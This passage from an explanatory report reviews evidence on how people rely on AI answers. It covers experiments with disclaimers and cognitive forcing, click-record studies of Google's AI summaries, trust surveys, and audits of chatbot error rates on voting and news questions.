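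Among people who enjoyed thinking, trust was significantly lower with forcing (3.56 out of 5, compared with 3.89), and so was willingness to use the system (3.44, compared with 3.75). The other group's ratings did not change significantly. A company that judged these designs by user ratings might drop them because the people they helped most rated them lower.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. The length of a pause may also matter. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier evidence that people skim when an interface slows them too little, and that too much delay burdens them needlessly.

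A pause also gives people no guidance on what to look for. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows food scientists the evidence behind an AI's answer before the answer itself. Some of the six researchers who tried it traced discrepancies back to the evidence or recognised gaps in it. But they couldn't notice that a fact was missing if it wasn't in the retrieved evidence and they didn't already know it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether seeing the evidence first reduced over-reliance.

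### Whether people also reject good advice

Raees and Papangelis found mixed results overall for interventions meant to improve reliance on AI, but they list cognitive forcing among those that have worked. The best test with a language model suggests that when interventions lead people to follow bad advice less often, it is often because they follow all advice less often. In that test, Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) gave 400 American online workers two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, and answered again, with small bonuses for accuracy.

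One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer but left them to work out the last step. Half the advice on the logic questions was right. The first two rows of the table cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two show what those rates would give in 100 such cases if the advice were right in 80 of them.

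| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Right advice followed, of 80 | 53 | 57 | 42 | 46 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 20 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced over-reliance. Both also seem to have made people reject more right advice, though these increases were not statistically significant. In the 80–20 example, highlighting would lead people to reject about four more pieces of wrong advice and about 11 more pieces of right advice.

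The trade-off was clearer in the jar task, where making people finish the calculation themselves reduced their reliance on good advice as well as bad. If any movement towards the advice counts as relying on it, people given plain advice relied on 91% of the advice that would have improved their estimate and 85% of the advice that wouldn't. When they had to finish the calculation, both figures fell significantly, to 67% and 57%. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think the advice was worth the extra work. Effort also mattered in five experiments that *AI Watchdog* cites, where explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone.

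The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, where it was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, and it took people little extra time. But it did not significantly improve that ratio with the jars, and the logic result comes from just two questions. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio 12 times across the interventions and tasks, so one significant result could easily have arisen by chance. They also warn that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every day. The disclaimer included an instruction to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked people not to consult other sources, so any benefit must have come from thinking harder.

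None of the interventions significantly changed accuracy on either task. On the logic questions, people gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

Bo and colleagues point out that answering before seeing advice is itself a kind of cognitive forcing. Even the group given plain advice had therefore received one intervention, so the experiment measures what the other interventions add to it. Most studies of reliance on AI also have participants answer first, so they may underestimate how often people follow wrong answers when they go straight to a chatbot.

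The table lists what changed with each intervention. A dash means that the results described here don't cover that outcome.

| Intervention | Trust and other ratings | Agreement | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon (Liao and Sundar) | No fall from the icon alone | – | – |
| Check button, optional or required (Liao and Sundar) | Lower among people who clicked | People who clicked accepted false claims less | Nearly half clicked when it was optional |
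| Disclaimer on search answers (Knor and colleagues) | – | – | No significant rise in intention to check |
| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" (Kıyak and colleagues) | – | No change | – |
| Disclaimer on advice (Bo and colleagues) | Advice seemed less helpful | Better ratio of right to wrong advice followed, logic questions only | Outside sources not allowed |
| Highlighting (Bo and colleagues) | Advice seemed less helpful and less accurate | Less wrong advice followed on logic questions | Outside sources not allowed |
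| Answer implied (Bo and colleagues) | Advice seemed less helpful | Less wrong advice followed; less good advice too with the jars | Outside sources not allowed |
| Answering first, waiting or asking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Slightly lower trust, not significant | Wrong suggestions followed less (48%, compared with 64%) | – |

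## Click records, surveys and error rates from systems in public use

In the experiments on chatbots, researchers usually chose the questions, and participants had little reason to care about the answers. Browsing records show what people do with their own questions. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on data from 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

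| What people did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the remaining visits, users searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't on the results page. The 1% click rate for links in the summary is about three times the rate at which Wikipedia readers click references, but still far below 5%.

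Some of these clicks may be in the wrong row or column, because Pew repeated each search in April to find out whether it produced a summary, and Google may have shown users something different in March. Mislabelled pages would probably make the two columns look more alike than they were. Pew also collected only the first three sources in each summary, so it could have missed clicks on later ones.

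A bigger problem is that Google doesn't add summaries at random. In Pew's records, they appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of searches of ten words or more, and 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why". Someone who types the name of their bank will click through to its website with or without a summary, while someone who asks how many ounces there are in a pound may find the answer in the extracts under the links and have no need to click. People could therefore click less on pages with summaries even if the summaries had no effect.

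### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a field experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The other 295 were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search tool. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed.

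The extension also recorded when it had hidden a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that triggered a summary in both groups. About 42% of searches did.

| | Google as usual | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered a summary** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
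| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

Summaries reduced these users' clicks to outside websites by 38%, although Google has long maintained that its summaries don't take clicks from websites, according to Thubron in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more often. On searches that triggered no summary, the extension made little difference to how the two groups behaved.

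The table also shows that a comparison like Pew's would have been only slightly off in this sample. Among people using Google as usual, searches with a summary led to 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one, and the estimated effect of the summaries themselves, from the experiment, was 0.24 fewer clicks. When summaries were hidden, people clicked almost as often after searches that would normally trigger one as after other searches. The type of question therefore probably explains only a small part of Pew's gap, although Google showed summaries on fewer searches in 2025, and perhaps on different ones.

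Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Most of the clicks they displaced would have gone to the first three results. Summaries lower down made no difference (0.68 clicks with them, 0.69 without). Position bias would predict this pattern, but Google decides where each summary goes, so searches with a summary at the top may also have differed from searches with one lower down.

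Of the three arrangements, AI Mode is the most like a chatbot. People using it made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people using Google as usual. These figures understate the difference, because a conversation could include several questions. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have been keener on AI. The group also had to use AI Mode for every search, so some of their clicks were presumably attempts to reach a particular website.

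The experiment is unusual in measuring both trust and behaviour in ordinary use. Participants rated their trust in AI-generated information before it began. On searches that triggered a summary, people who rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5 made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks than the rest when the summary was visible, and about 0.02 fewer when it was hidden. This fits the idea that trusting people are more willing to stop at the summary, but the difference between 0.10 and 0.02 was not statistically significant. The corresponding difference was significant when comparing people who felt comfortable using AI tools to find information with the rest, so familiarity may matter more than trust.

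At the end, people with and without summaries gave Google the same average ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5. The people who remained in AI Mode gave ratings between 2.9 and 3.2. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries take traffic from websites without measurably improving the user's experience. The ratings are a weak test of this, because they concerned Google as a whole and more than half of the searches in either group had no summary. People who hadn't noticed that summaries were missing also had little reason to rate Google lower. A summary might still save a few seconds or prevent a mistake without changing anyone's opinion of Google.

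### Whether fewer clicks mean less checking

Many of the clicks lost in the 38% drop were probably not checks, so the figure doesn't measure a drop in checking. For example, someone might search for whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood pressure tablets. Without a summary, they open a health website and believe what it says. With a summary, they read and believe that instead. In both cases they rely on one source and don't check it.

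A click is better evidence of checking when the person already has an answer, as they do after reading a summary. People clicked no outside link in 72% of searches that showed a summary, so they clicked to check it in at most 28%. As with Wikipedia's references, though, not clicking doesn't show that they believed what they had read.

Replacing a web page with a summary could still leave people better or worse informed. Summaries often draw on much the same websites that appear in ordinary results. In Pew's records, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results, though government websites were more common in summaries (6%, compared with 2%). Most summaries cited at least three sources, so they might correct a mistake that someone would have picked up from a single page. But the typical summary was only 67 words long, which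 leaves little room for exceptions, and Google's software can misreport a page that is itself correct. Finding out which matters more would require testing what people believe after searching, which neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen did.

### What people say about trust

Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 Americans about AI summaries in each of two surveys, in August 2025 and August 2026. The 2025 figures come from its report *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. For 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports how many people see them, and the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) gives Pew's figures for usefulness and trust.

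| | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See AI summaries often or extremely often | 45% | 59% |
| Find them extremely or very useful* | 20% | 25% |
| Have at least some trust in them* | 53% | 58% |

*Among people who have seen them.

In 2025, only 6% said they trusted the summaries a lot. The rise in overall trust is probably too large to be due to chance, but it could have happened without anyone changing their mind. More people had seen a summary by 2026, and the newcomers may have been more trusting than those who noticed the summaries early.

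Distrust doesn't seem to make people open the sources. In 2025, 46% of people who had seen summaries had little or no trust in them. That spring, Pew found that people clicked on a source in 1% of the summaries they saw. Even if distrustful people made all of those clicks, they opened a source in only about 2% of their summaries, assuming they saw as many as everyone else. They may have skipped the summaries and used the ordinary results, but people didn't click on those often either.

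Trust in chatbots is much higher among people who use them. The Reuters Institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories for its Digital News Report 2026, according to the University of Oxford. A fifth of them said they trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted the news in general, Press Gazette reports. Among active users, 44% trusted AI-generated news, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Good experiences with chatbots may have raised users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to use them.

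Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and about four in ten used them to search for information. People who didn't use chatbots most often cited lack of interest, but concern about accuracy was also one of the main reasons, so surveys limited to users leave out many of the most sceptical people. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly everyone who used chatbots for health found the information helpful. This measures satisfaction, since people can find advice helpful without knowing whether it is right.

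### What people say they do, and what they do

In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), 58% of American adults said they referred to AI summaries when searching, and one in ten said they read only the summary and never scrolled further. The click records suggest stopping at the results page is much more common than that.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adults who said they read only the summary (Morning Consult, 2025) | 10% |
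| Visits to a page with a summary that led to no click on any of its links (Pew, March 2025) | about 91% |
| Searches with a summary that led to no outside click (Agarwal and Sen, early 2026) | 72% |

People may still have answered the survey honestly. Someone who scrolls through the ordinary results and reads the extracts without clicking does look at more than the summary. Respondents were also describing their usual habits, whereas the records count individual searches. But a company that relied on the survey would greatly overestimate how often people open a page.

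People seem more candid about how they use chatbots. The Decoder reports that only 4% say they regularly click through to the original sources of AI-generated news. That is close to the recorded behaviour if it means 4% of active users, but if it means 4% of everyone surveyed, it could be a large share of users, since only 10% of people get news from chatbots each week.

None of these surveys can be matched to their respondents' browsing. When Kim and colleagues compared people's answers with their browsing in a study of hedging, people seemed to overstate how often they checked the links.

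Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that seven in ten American adults at least sometimes get news from search engines, often to learn more about a story or find out whether it is true. But 59% of adults now often see an AI summary when they search, so someone who uses Google to check a chatbot's answer may just read a second AI answer, possibly drawn from the same pages.

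### How often the answers are wrong

Not checking is a mistake only where errors are common or costly, and error rates vary considerably with the subject and the chatbot.

Chatbots often make harmful errors about voting rules. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics and found that 14% of their answers were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

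Few people were exposed to these errors. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults used chatbots for this information, and most of them asked about candidates or issues.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure, which headlines often used, includes answers with problems other than false claims. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.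 All four companies have changed their models since then, so the figures may no longer describe what users see.

Readers notice some of these errors. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in Pew's August 2026 survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. If one answer in five still had a major accuracy problem, someone who read ten answers would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Some of the people who rarely or never notice errors are therefore probably missing them, though others may use chatbots too rarely to have seen many. Plainspoke reports that only 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true.

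Benchmarks of factual accuracy use harder questions than most people ask, so their scores don't measure how often a model is wrong on everyday questions. On Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark, published in December 2025, the best model overall was Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 76% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, 84% on a different set for which it could search the web, and 46% on questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better.

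| Subject | Systems and date | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting logistics | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | Wrong or outdated answer | 14% |
| News | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, 2025 | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Patients' questions | Public chatbots, in the audit Kubsch cites | Unsafe answer | 5–13% |
| Hard questions, with web search | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | Question not answered correctly | 16% |

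The rates are not directly comparable, because the testers defined failure differently. The testers also chose the questions themselves, and audits are less likely to include a question about a recipe or a spreadsheet formula than one about an election. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would require a random sample of the questions people ask.

Under the earlier rule for when to check an answer, a check that costs $0.33 of someone's time and corrects 80% of errors is worthwhile at a 14% error rate if a wrong answer would cost more than about $2.95. The threshold is about $4.10 at ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten on voting questions, and about $1.25 at Claude's rate of one in three. Someone who wants to vote would presumably put a much higher price on missing the registration deadline, and they can check it on the election office's website in a minute or two. Relying on any of these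 chatbots for the deadline is therefore a mistake, but relying on one for the year a film came out usually isn't, even at the same error rate, because less is at stake.
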